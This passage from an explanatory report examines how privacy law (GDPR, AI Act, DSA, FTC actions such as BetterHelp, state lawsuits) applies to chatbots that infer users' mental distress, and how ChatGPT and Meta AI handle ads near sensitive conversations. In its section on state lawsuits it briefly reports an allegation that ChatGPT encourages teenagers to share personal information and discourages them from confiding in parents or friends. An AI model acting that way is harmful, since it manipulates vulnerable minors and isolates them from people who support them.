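European regulators have had chances to apply these rulings to chatbots. Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend that can act as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the app in February 2023 and later fined Luka €5 million, as it announced in *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* (2025).

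The Garante found that when it blocked Replika, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka said minors could not use the app but had no way of checking users' ages, and the checks it introduced later were deficient. The Garante ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka had already appealed by the time the Garante announced the fine in May 2025.

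The decision does little to clarify the status of mental health inferences. In its announcement, the Garante describes Replika as a possible therapist but does not mention health data. A summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, lists provisions on legal basis, transparency and the design of the service, but not Article 9. The Garante may not have needed Article 9, because a company that has no legal basis under Article 6 is already breaking the law, whether or not the data are sensitive.

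The Garante also fined Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, €158,000 on 3 July 2026 after an investigation that began in November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). It again found breaches of the rules on transparency and design but not of Article 9. It also found a breach of Article 35, which requires a company to assess the risks in advance when its processing is likely to endanger people's rights. An honest assessment of a companion chatbot would have to consider what the conversations reveal about users' mental health, so this duty could bring the issue before regulators even if they do not rely on Article 9.

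### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly do not cover chatbots that work with text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which is data, such as a facial image, produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It bans employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data as well. In other settings, the Act requires those who use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

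The words of a message are not biometric data. If a user tells a chatbot about crying on the commute, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition can therefore apply when software infers sadness from a tremor in the user's voice, but not when it infers sadness from typed words. This distinction makes sense for a law concerned with the use of cameras and microphones to read the emotions of people who had said nothing, but not for chatbots, since the text of a long conversation may well reveal more about a person's mental health than their face does. An employer that analysed workers' chats for signs of burnout would probably fall outside the Act's ban, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

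The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent. If an inference of depression is health data, a platform may not use it to choose an advertisement for antidepressants, or for anything else, even if the user has agreed. Platforms also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

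The ban covers only "online platforms", services that store information and spread it to the public at users' request. Facebook and Instagram qualify, but a chatbot that answers one person in private arguably does not, because it does not spread what that person types. The ban might therefore prevent a company from using an inference to target advertisements on a social network but not in a separate chatbot, where the company would still need explicit consent under the GDPR.

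### The digital omnibus

The European Commission has proposed a partial response to the objection that too much data now counts as sensitive. Its digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws published on 19 November 2025, would keep the definition of health data but add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. A company would have to take steps to avoid collecting special category data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could leave the data in place but would have to stop the AI from using it in output or disclosing it to others.

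This would help a developer whose training text happens to contain someone's account of a breakdown. It would probably not cover a suicide classifier, because a company that builds a system to produce health data cannot claim to be avoiding such data. The same problem would apply to safety summaries like OpenAI's, since they exist to influence ChatGPT's later replies.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor gave the omnibus as a whole conditional support, with serious reservations about some parts, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR Update*. Later that month, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped several of the Commission's other changes to the GDPR, including a new definition of personal data. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The AI exception was still under discussion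 in March, when Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology could fragment the law, in comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*.

ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the omnibus's proposed changes to the AI Act by the end of May. They had reached no political agreement on the GDPR changes by mid-2026. Without one, a company that wants to look for distress in Europeans' conversations has to rely on the existing exceptions, which usually means asking for explicit consent.

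## BetterHelp and other enforcement against health apps

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's Article 9 for health information outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has built a partial substitute from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its most useful case for chatbots is its 2023 complaint against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, in which it treated the mere fact that someone had signed up as information about that person's health.

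### What BetterHelp promised and what it shared

BetterHelp matches customers with licensed therapists, and at the time charged $60 to $90 a week. It also ran Faithful Counseling for Christians, Pride Counseling for LGBTQ people and Teen Counseling. According to the complaint that accompanies the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, people had to fill in a mental health questionnaire before signing up. The questions covered overwhelming sadness, thoughts of being better off dead, medication and previous therapy.

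A banner above each question described the answers as "general and anonymous background information". From at least August 2017, people who reached the medication question also read that any information in the questionnaire would "stay private between you and your counselor". BetterHelp narrowed this promise after the FTC began investigating. In December 2020 it changed "any information provided in this questionnaire" to "this information", and a month later to "your health information". It removed the sentence in October 2021. On the three specialised services, BetterHelp also promised to keep email addresses "strictly private".

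The complaint lists what advertising companies received in the meantime.

| Recipient | What BetterHelp sent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | More than 7 million email addresses | 2017–2018 |
| Facebook | The fact that over 1.5 million people had been in therapy before | November 2018–March 2020 |
| Facebook | The fact that over 3.5 million people had called their finances "good" or "fair" | October 2018–November 2020 |
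| Snapchat | Email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors | January 2019 |
| Criteo, an advertising technology firm | Over 70,000 email addresses, some from Pride Counseling and Faithful Counseling | July 2018–January 2019 |
| Pinterest | Visitors' email addresses | August 2019–September 2020 |

BetterHelp used the data to advertise again to people who had visited without paying, and to find other people who resembled its customers. According to the complaint, this brought in hundreds of thousands of new users. BetterHelp also accepted the advertising companies' standard terms, some of which let those companies use the data for their own research and product development.

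Before uploading email addresses to Facebook, BetterHelp "hashed" them, turning each one into a string of letters and numbers. Hashing protects the addresses if someone steals the list, but it does not hide them from Facebook. The same address always produces the same string, so Facebook could hash its users' addresses and look for matches. It matched over 4 million people to their accounts.

BetterHelp also disguised some answers. If a visitor reported having been in therapy, the tracking code sent Facebook an event called "AddToWishlist", a name meant for online shopping. But in July 2018 a junior marketing analyst at BetterHelp told a Facebook employee what the event meant. A chatbot company that sent its partners a label such as "segment 14" instead of "possible depression" would face the same problem, because an employee could tell them what the label meant.

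### Why an email address counted as health information

The FTC argued that each email address was health information even without any answers attached. BetterHelp collected addresses only from people who had taken steps to get therapy, so giving Facebook an address revealed that the person was seeking or already receiving therapy. According to the complaint, BetterHelp understood this. One of its senior employees acknowledged to FTC staff that people want the fact that they are in therapy kept private.

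The case rests almost entirely on facts of this kind. In a notice the FTC required it to send to users, BetterHelp said it had not shared their messages, journal entries or transcripts with the advertising companies. Facebook therefore received no descriptions of anyone's depression, but it did not need them to conclude that a person probably had some trouble with their mental health.

The FTC treated the addresses of people who filled in BetterHelp's questionnaire as health information, even though some of them may have filled it in out of curiosity. The EU Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about pharmacy orders, where the conclusion about the customer's health was also only probable.

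How much a list of a chatbot's users reveals about their mental health depends on what else people use the chatbot for. A list of people who signed up for a therapy chatbot such as Ash would reveal about as much as BetterHelp's list did, while a list of ChatGPT users would reveal almost nothing, because people use ChatGPT for everything from taxes to recipes. But on the FTC's reasoning, a list of ChatGPT users who had been shown a crisis line would be health information, even if it contained only email addresses.

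No court has ruled on that reasoning. BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the case shows how the FTC interpreted the law in 2023 but does not bind courts.

### The payment and the order

BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds to people who had signed up and paid between August 2017 and December 2020. The FTC called this its first action to return money to consumers whose health data a company had compromised. The sum was about four days of BetterHelp's 2021 revenue. Divided evenly among the at least 917,000 Americans who became paying users from 2018 to 2020, it would come to less than $9 each. Visitors who filled in the questionnaire but never paid got no money, although BetterHelp had shared their data too.

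The restrictions in the FTC's order matter more than the payment. The order became final in July 2023 and lasts 20 years. It forbids BetterHelp to give third parties "Treatment Information" for advertising, even with the customer's consent. BetterHelp may share personal data for other purposes only with express consent, which it must request separately from its privacy policy. It must also tell the companies that received the data to delete it, publish a schedule for deleting the data it holds, and have an outside assessor check its privacy programme every two years.

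The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines Treatment Information to include the creation of an account, any answer to a questionnaire, and anything derived from these, such as "inferred, emergent, or algorithmic data". A risk score that BetterHelp calculated from a customer's answers would therefore have the same protection as the answers. The definition is close to Washington's definition of consumer health data, but the order binds only BetterHelp.

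The order also leaves BetterHelp free to draw inferences for its own use. A contractor that works only on BetterHelp's instructions does not count as a third party, so BetterHelp could hire a firm to scan messages for suicide risk without the customer consent that the order requires for other sharing.

### Five related cases

Regulators and private plaintiffs have brought similar cases against other health companies, with several different legal theories.

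| Case | What revealed something about health | Legal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, discounts on medicines (FTC, 2023) | Medicines that users had bought | Deception, unfairness, breach rule | $1.5 million penalty |
| Premom, ovulation tracking (FTC, 2023) | Names of actions in the app, such as logging fertility data | Deception, unfairness, breach rule | $100,000 federal penalty, and as much again to two states and the District of Columbia |
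| Cerebral, online mental health care (FTC, 2024) | Details of nearly 3.2 million people, sent through tracking tools | Deception, unfairness | More than $7 million, mostly refunds over its cancellation practices |
| Healthline, health articles (California, 2025) | Titles of the articles people read | State privacy statute | $1.55 million |
| Flo, period tracking (private lawsuit, 2025) | Answers about periods and pregnancy | Interception | Jury verdict against Meta |

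GoodRx settled about a month before BetterHelp. In both cases the FTC alleged that the company had broken its promises, and also that using health information without "affirmative express consent" was unfair. WilmerHale's *FTC Continues Enforcement Focus on the Use and Disclosure of Health Information* (2023) calls this an aggressive interpretation of the agency's powers.

GoodRx was also the first case under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires apps that hold personal health records outside HIPAA to notify users and the FTC of a breach. The FTC treated GoodRx's own sharing of data without permission as a breach, and in 2024 it amended the rule to include unauthorised disclosures expressly. It also explained that the rule can cover health information that a company infers from other data, such as a person's location or recent purchases. The rule allows the FTC to seek civil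 penalties for a first violation, which section 5 alone does not.

Healthline's case is the closest to a mental health inference, because its readers had disclosed nothing about their health. California's attorney general alleged that the company had shared article titles with advertisers, including some that suggested the reader had recently been diagnosed with a particular condition. The reader might have been a worried friend, but an advertiser would probably infer that the reader had the condition. Healthline agreed to stop sharing such titles.

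The period-tracking app Flo settled with the FTC in 2021, without a fine, over sharing users' data with companies including Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. Users also sued. Google agreed to settle for $48 million and Flo for $8 million, but Meta went to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated California's Invasion of Privacy Act by using code in the app to record what women entered about their periods and pregnancies. The statute allows $5,000 per violation, so the potential damages for a large class of users are very high. Meta disputed the verdict.

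### Testing the theories on a chatbot

Suppose a company states in its privacy policy that its chatbot looks for signs of distress, stores a risk score with each account and shares data with service providers. A user sends a message about crying on the commute, and the system stores "possible depression".

To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that the company was likely to mislead reasonable users about something that mattered to them. This claim would probably fail if the privacy policy is accurate and the company has not contradicted it elsewhere. An accurate policy does not excuse a more prominent false promise, however. BetterHelp's privacy policy said from September 2020 that the company might disclose data for advertising, but the FTC alleged that the deception continued until that December, when the intake questionnaire was still promising that answers would stay between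 the visitor and the counsellor. If a chatbot tells a user "this stays between us", its maker could face a similar claim.

OpenAI says it does not infer characteristics about users from sensitive data, but its safety summaries may contradict that statement. If a court found a contradiction, an enforcer could call the statement deceptive.

The FTC can prove **unfairness** without proving deception. It must show that a practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Against BetterHelp, the FTC counted as injuries stigma, embarrassment, emotional distress, possible effects on jobs, housing and insurance, and the extra money customers had paid for privacy they did not receive. This gives the FTC an easier task than an individual suing under Washington's Act, who cannot rely on distress alone.

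One of the two unfairness counts against BetterHelp objected to collecting and using health information without express consent, as well as to disclosing it. Taken literally, that count would mean a chatbot company could not rely on its privacy policy for consent. However, the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *FTC to Advertisers* that the two counts did not match the separate injuries the FTC had described. That weakness would matter in a case against a chatbot company. BetterHelp's customers were injured, if at all, because Facebook learned that they wanted therapy. If a chatbot company used a mental health score only to decide when to display a crisis line, no outsider would learn anything and the score might save a life, so the FTC would struggle to show that the harm outweighed the benefit. It would have a much better case if the company used the score to sell sleeping aids.

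The FTC might also argue that a user in crisis cannot reasonably avoid a practice that the company describes only in its privacy policy. This seems factually right, but the same argument would apply to nearly everything in every privacy policy, so a court might hesitate to accept it.

The breach rule applies only if the company discloses the score without the user's authorisation, not if it merely keeps it. The rule also covers only personal health records, meaning electronic records that an app manages mainly for the individual and that can draw on more than one source. A chatbot that imports data from a fitness tracker could well qualify, but it is doubtful that an ordinary ChatGPT account would. The rule does not define authorisation, so the company could argue that users gave it by accepting the policy. The FTC would probably answer that users authorise very little by accepting a vague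 reference to "service providers". The agency did not use the rule against BetterHelp.

Interception law is about outsiders who listen in. Meta lost because it recorded information that women thought they were giving to Flo. A chatbot company is the intended recipient of a user's message and has to process it to reply, so its own risk score is hard to describe as eavesdropping. Users in *P.M. v. OpenAI* still alleged that OpenAI violated wiretap laws by collecting what they typed into ChatGPT, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI. The eavesdropping theory fits better when an advertising company's code captures the conversation. Even then, a policy may help the defence. OpenAI is relying on its own policy in a suit over trackers on ChatGPT's site, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026).

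### When a company keeps its promises

Most of this body of law would therefore not stop a company from scanning every conversation for signs of mania, keeping the results for ten years and using them to make its chatbot more engaging, as long as it described the practice honestly and shared nothing with outsiders. The only federal theory left would be unfairness, which the FTC has mostly used in cases that also involved broken promises. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists eight counts against BetterHelp, six of which alleged deception.

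Enforcement of this kind can encourage companies to promise less. BetterHelp's changes to one sentence between 2020 and 2021 show how this might happen. Each version promised slightly less than the one before, and a visitor who read only the last version might not have noticed that "your health information" could leave out an email address. A chatbot company whose lawyers have studied the case may avoid reassuring users about privacy, which is more honest but does not make their conversations more private.

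California's case against Healthline partly fills this gap. The attorney general relied on a rule that a business may use personal information only for purposes consistent with what consumers reasonably expect. The content and prominence of a company's disclosures are relevant to those expectations but do not settle them. A user who asks a chatbot for help with insomnia might expect it to remember the problem the next day, but would hardly expect the company to use that information a year later to identify lonely customers who might buy a subscription, even if a sentence in the policy allowed it. Laws like Washington's go further by requiring consent or necessity for the inference itself.

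### The FTC's inquiry into chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Among other things, the FTC asked the companies how they use or share personal information from users' conversations and how they monitor for harm. A full answer to the second question would presumably have to describe how they detect distress. But the inquiry is mainly about children. In a separate statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said she expected it to show how old the users of companion chatbots are, how long they spend with them, which characters they prefer and how common sexual conversations are. The FTC could therefore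 document how companies handle a lonely teenager's messages without considering whether an inference of loneliness is health data. It does not appear to have published any results.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios's reporting, which Zweifel-Keegan summarises in *A view from DC*. The FTC would look for deception by comparing a company's marketing with its privacy policy. Unlike the 2025 study, a civil investigative demand can lead to a case like BetterHelp's, and the FTC sent BetterHelp one in 2020. Neither the study nor the demands have yet led to a public order about mental health inferences.

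### The eight state lawsuits

On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed in late October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

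The privacy claims in the suits are secondary and mostly concern minors. The states allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to identify which users were children. Montana relies on its general privacy statute and also alleges that OpenAI collected precise locations without consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents or friends. If Arizona can prove this, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that teenagers disclosed their troubles entirely voluntarily.

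Arkansas's claim comes closest to addressing inferences. Its law on children's and teenagers' privacy forbids companies from collecting minors' personal information in ways that do not fit the context of the service or the company's relationship with the minor. This standard resembles Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. A court applying it would have to decide what relationship a 15-year-old has with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT is like a tutor, collecting signs of depression goes beyond the relationship. If it is more like a confidant, noticing those signs fits the context fairly well, but using them for advertising does not. Arkansas also alleges that OpenAI collected minors' information for targeted advertising, which the same law bans.

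In the reported claims, the states do not object to distress detection as such, and they may end up asking for more of it. They blame OpenAI for failing to discourage suicide and for not checking ages properly, and OpenAI could fix either failure only by inferring more about its users. The states also want courts to order OpenAI to delete data. If a court ordered both the fixes and the deletion without reconciling them, OpenAI would have to recognise suicidal teenagers more reliably while erasing the earlier conversations that its alerts seem to depend on.

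## Advertising in ChatGPT and Meta AI

BetterHelp got into trouble for giving customers' data to advertising companies. A chatbot company can sell ads without sharing that data if it picks the ads itself and tells advertisers only how many people saw them. OpenAI sells ads this way in ChatGPT, where they appear below the reply that prompted them. Meta uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the ads people later see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram.

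The table compares the two designs. Its sources are OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, an announcement by Meta (2025), and, for the countries that Meta left out, MacRumors (2025).

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 February 2026, in the US | 16 December 2025 |
| What influences the ad | The current conversation, plus past chats, memories and reactions to ads if personalisation is on | Conversations with Meta AI, along with other activity on Meta's apps |
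| Mental health | No ads near the topic | Meta does not use conversations about health to show ads |
| Under-18s | No ads if OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is a minor | No age limit in the announcement |
| How to avoid it | Buy a Plus or Pro subscription, or accept fewer free messages | Do not use Meta AI |
| Places left out | No personalised ads at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | EU, UK and South Korea, for the time being |

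### Where OpenAI allows an ad

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, so someone researching recipes may see an ad for meal kits. At launch, OpenAI barred ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By August it had extended the ads to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

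The version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) dated 20 November gives more detailed rules. It lists three kinds of conversation that are too sensitive for ads:

- **Emotional dependence:** an unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT, for example when it displaces human support.
- **Mental and personal health:** a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress involving a specific person.
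- **Personal vulnerability:** a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or similar trouble.

The policy also excludes suicide and self-harm crises, but lists them among the contexts that are unsafe for advertisers' brands.

OpenAI's system applies these rules based on what the conversation is about, whether the sensitive subject is central to it, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation from ads. Fictional or educational treatment of a sensitive subject, such as a short story about self-harm, may still be excluded.

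The rule on passing references is understandable, because without it one mention of a stressful week could block ads in a long conversation about luggage. But people often mention their worst troubles in passing. Someone might write, "Any quick dinner ideas? I can't be bothered to eat lately." Because the conversation is about dinner, an ad for meal kits could well appear under the reply. OpenAI puts it more simply on its help page, where it says ads are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics.

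The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) how ChatGPT could tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. Even the advertising industry wanted clearer rules. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Snyder wrote for the NAI, an industry body, that OpenAI's policy depended on loosely defined terms such as "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys". The November version of the policy replaces these terms with examples, which helps, but it gives no error rate.

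### How health and insurance advertisers got in

OpenAI had signalled from the start that it might relax the ban. AdExchanger reported in February that the company planned to "expand responsibly" into sensitive subjects. In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice, though it still barred them from sensitive conversations. By June it was willing to approve individual health advertisers after a manual review, according to Snyder, and in July it clarified which categories and countries were eligible.

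The policy now lists nine categories of health advertiser that OpenAI may approve in the US, including health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements, and consumer medical devices and apps. Other kinds of insurance are eligible as financial services. OpenAI does not allow ads for health products that exploit distress or body image, and it generally prohibits medical advertising outside the US.

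An approved insurer still has to follow the placement rules. Its ads could appear below a general question about how deductibles work, but if the system works properly, they would not appear below a question about whether the user's plan covers a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

The change in April made the system's task harder. When all health topics were off limits, the system only had to recognise the subject. It now has to distinguish "How much sleep does an adult need?" from "I haven't slept in a week", which means judging whether a message is about a real person and how badly that person is doing.

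### Excluding distress requires finding it

The rule against showing ads to distressed users is meant to stop advertisers from exploiting their distress, but to follow it, OpenAI must infer whether a user is distressed before showing an ad. It has to check every conversation in which an ad might appear, including those of people who never signed up for Trusted Contact or any other safety feature.

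OpenAI's categories refer to "a real person's emotional vulnerability" and to distress "involving a specific person". A system cannot apply them without reaching a conclusion about someone, often the user. This makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it classifies conversations and not people.

This is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about a consumer. That statement briefly disappeared from the privacy policy in spring 2026, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. When WIRED asked, OpenAI called the removal an error and put back a similar sentence. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded the restored wording on 2 May. The system has to learn something about the user to withhold an ad, although OpenAI could argue that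 the purpose of the check is to withhold the ad rather than to learn about the user.

Users can delete their "ads data", which covers the ads they have seen and the topics used to personalise them, and OpenAI then removes it within 30 days. OpenAI does not say on its help page or in its ad policies whether this data includes the result of a distress check, or how long it keeps that result. It has a reason to keep the result for a while, because it promises to investigate ads that appear in the wrong place, and an investigator would want to know how the system had classified the conversation.

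If OpenAI linked such a label to an account, the label would probably be consumer health data under Washington law. Without consent, the company would then have to argue that the check was necessary. That argument is weaker than it is for suicide detection, because a person who writes about crying on the commute has asked for a reply, and the check is necessary only because OpenAI chose to sell ads. In the EU, OpenAI would probably need explicit consent.

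OpenAI could reduce the problem by deleting the label after using it once. It could also exclude conversations from advertising on very weak evidence, because by making a mistake it would lose only the revenue from one ad, while a mistaken alert to a parent could do real harm. Most people flagged on such weak evidence would not be in distress, which is another reason not to keep the labels.

A conversation without ads could still affect which ads the user sees later. For example, a user might send the commute message on Monday and see no ads, then ask for help choosing a mattress on Tuesday. If personalisation and memory are on, OpenAI may use past chats and memories to choose Tuesday's ad. OpenAI does not state in its published rules that it excludes sensitive conversations from this process. Snyder warns companies against turning such conversations into lasting categories for targeting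 ads.

In a letter published in January, Senator Edward Markey asked OpenAI whether it would process information from sensitive conversations for advertising (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He wanted an answer by 12 February, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an August notice in which OpenAI promised to ask users before personalising their ads. The promise probably applies to countries where ads arrived later, because personalised ads have been available in ChatGPT since the American test began in February.

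### What a missing ad reveals

When users who normally see ads see none in a conversation about their marriage, they usually have little reason to conclude that ChatGPT has classified them as vulnerable. There may have been no suitable advertiser, or the conversation may have touched on politics.

Suppose that OpenAI excludes 1 in 100 conversations from advertising because of distress, and that ads appear in 20% of the other 99. About 79 of those 99 would also have no ad, so a conversation without one would have only about a 1.2% chance of having been excluded for distress. If ads appeared in 90% of the other conversations, only about ten of them would have no ad, and the chance would rise to about 9%. These percentages are invented to illustrate that a missing ad would be stronger evidence of distress if ads were more common.

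Advertisers cannot see which conversations had no ads, because OpenAI gives them only totals, but they may learn more from the ads that do appear. They can give OpenAI "context hints" about where an ad would fit. If a seller of sleep supplements asks for its ad to appear next to questions about sleep, it can guess that people who click the ad have been asking about sleep, and it may learn who they are if they order. OpenAI plans guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make such guesses less precise.

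### Meta AI and interests that stand in for a condition

In Meta's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. The company says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show people ads. The list closely resembles the GDPR's special categories, although Meta left the EU out of the launch.

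The promise covers ads, but Meta also uses the conversations to choose posts and short videos, and its announcement does not exclude conversations about health from this use. If someone tells Meta AI that they feel hopeless, Meta could in principle show them more videos about hopelessness without breaking its promise. Those videos might affect that person more than an ad would.

What counts as "health" is also unclear. A conversation about a diagnosis of depression clearly does, but Meta does not mention loneliness, grief or a bad mood, all of which OpenAI's policy at least partly covers. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* points out that definitions of sensitive topics vary and that Meta could misclassify a conversation. Meta has to recognise a conversation about health before it can exclude it, which is the same paradox as in OpenAI's design. Meta's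 announcement does not explain how it recognises these conversations or what it keeps.

Interests can also indicate a health condition. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, has raised this "proxy audience" problem, according to My Privacy Blog's *The social media giant just monetized your chatbot interactions*. A user might ask Meta AI about weighted blankets, herbal tea and podcasts to listen to at three in the morning. None of these is a health topic, but if an advertiser could target people interested in all three, it would reach many with insomnia or anxiety, even if Meta had never labelled anyone with either. Data brokers reason the same way when they treat buying plus-size clothing as a sign of depression risk. A filter that blocks only the word "health" and the names of illnesses would not block these interests.

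Meta has not been much clearer about age. It told Fortune (2025) that its protections for teenagers extend to its AI. Instagram puts teenagers on its strictest setting for sensitive content, and those under 16 need a parent's permission to change it. This setting limits what Instagram recommends, but parents cannot tell from it whether Meta uses teenagers' conversations with its AI to choose ads.

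Users can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (*Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, 2025) that users cannot opt out of having their chatbot conversations used to personalise ads. Meta will not use WhatsApp users' chats with Meta AI to personalise its other apps unless they have linked their accounts. The launch went ahead as planned, and 36 privacy and consumer groups complained to the FTC, according to Nutech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2026).

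### The lawsuit over trackers on ChatGPT's website

The rules on ad placement do not control what other code on a chatbot's website might send to advertising companies. In *Couture v. OpenAI*, filed in the Southern District of California on 13 May 2026, a ChatGPT user alleges that trackers sent information about users' queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI argues that the plaintiff consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy.

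ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title, which also appears on the browser tab. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land (2026), Meta's tracking pixel copied the title and sent it to Meta with a cookie that identified the user's Facebook account. Google's code allegedly collected the title too, along with identifiers that included a hashed email address.

If this is right, the commute message could have produced a title such as "Sleeplessness and crying at work", and Meta could have received it with the user's identity. Because ChatGPT generates the title, it would be a language model's summary rather than the user's own words, and might contain a mental health inference.

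The evidence made public so far is less sensitive. The complaint's example, from April 2026, is a conversation titled "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". The plaintiff, Amargo Couture, also says she entered queries about her health and finances, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*. PPC Land quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, who wondered whether OpenAI instructs its model to keep health information out of titles. He did not know, and the answer may emerge only in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's records.

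OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case in July, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026), and MediaPost reported that it was pressing the request in August. Judge Marilyn Huff does not appear to have ruled on it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reported on a similar suit in northern California. The plaintiff dropped that suit before the court reached a decision.

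Litigation against other companies suggests that the consent defence may not end the case at this stage. In June 2026 a federal judge in northern California let a wiretap claim proceed against the pharmacy company Express Scripts over its use of Meta's pixel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026), apparently about the same decision, reports that the judge refused to dismiss claims about health information on the ground of consent. A court might treat ChatGPT differently, since people also use it for things unrelated to health, such as checking football results.

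A judge in a privacy suit against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The ruling concerned a clause on where users can sue, but OpenAI's defence also depends on whether users had fair notice of what they were accepting.

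Couture is seeking damages under federal law and under the California statute that a jury found Meta had violated in the Flo case. Her lawyers estimate that the case could cover millions of people. About two weeks before she sued, OpenAI disclosed in a new privacy policy that it shares some user information with marketing partners, according to PPC Land. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* reports that a spokesperson told Adweek that OpenAI does not share conversations with marketers but may share cookie or device identifiers if users have not opted out. The title of a conversation might reveal much more than such an identifier, which reveals little by itself.

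### Profiting from distress

In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026) argue that chatbot companies are turning distress into a commodity. They imagine one person who tells a chatbot about their insomnia and later sees ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and another who discusses their body image and then sees ads for cosmetic procedures. They do not document an actual case. But OpenAI's current policy lets it approve American advertisers of supplements and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, so whether users see such ads after similar conversations depends on how well the placement rules work and how OpenAI uses past conversations.

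A company can also profit from distress without showing ads in distressed conversations. A lonely person who has grown attached to a chatbot may return many times a day and see ads whenever the conversation turns to dinner or travel. A critic quoted by Fortune similarly argued that advertising gives Meta more reason to keep people chatting. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

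OpenAI mainly answers its critics by saying that ads pay for free access. Running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and the NYU center cites internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss in 2026. The argument has some force, because people who cannot afford a therapist may be among those who most need a free chatbot. Meta instead appeals to relevance, arguing in its announcement that many people expect their activity to shape what they see.

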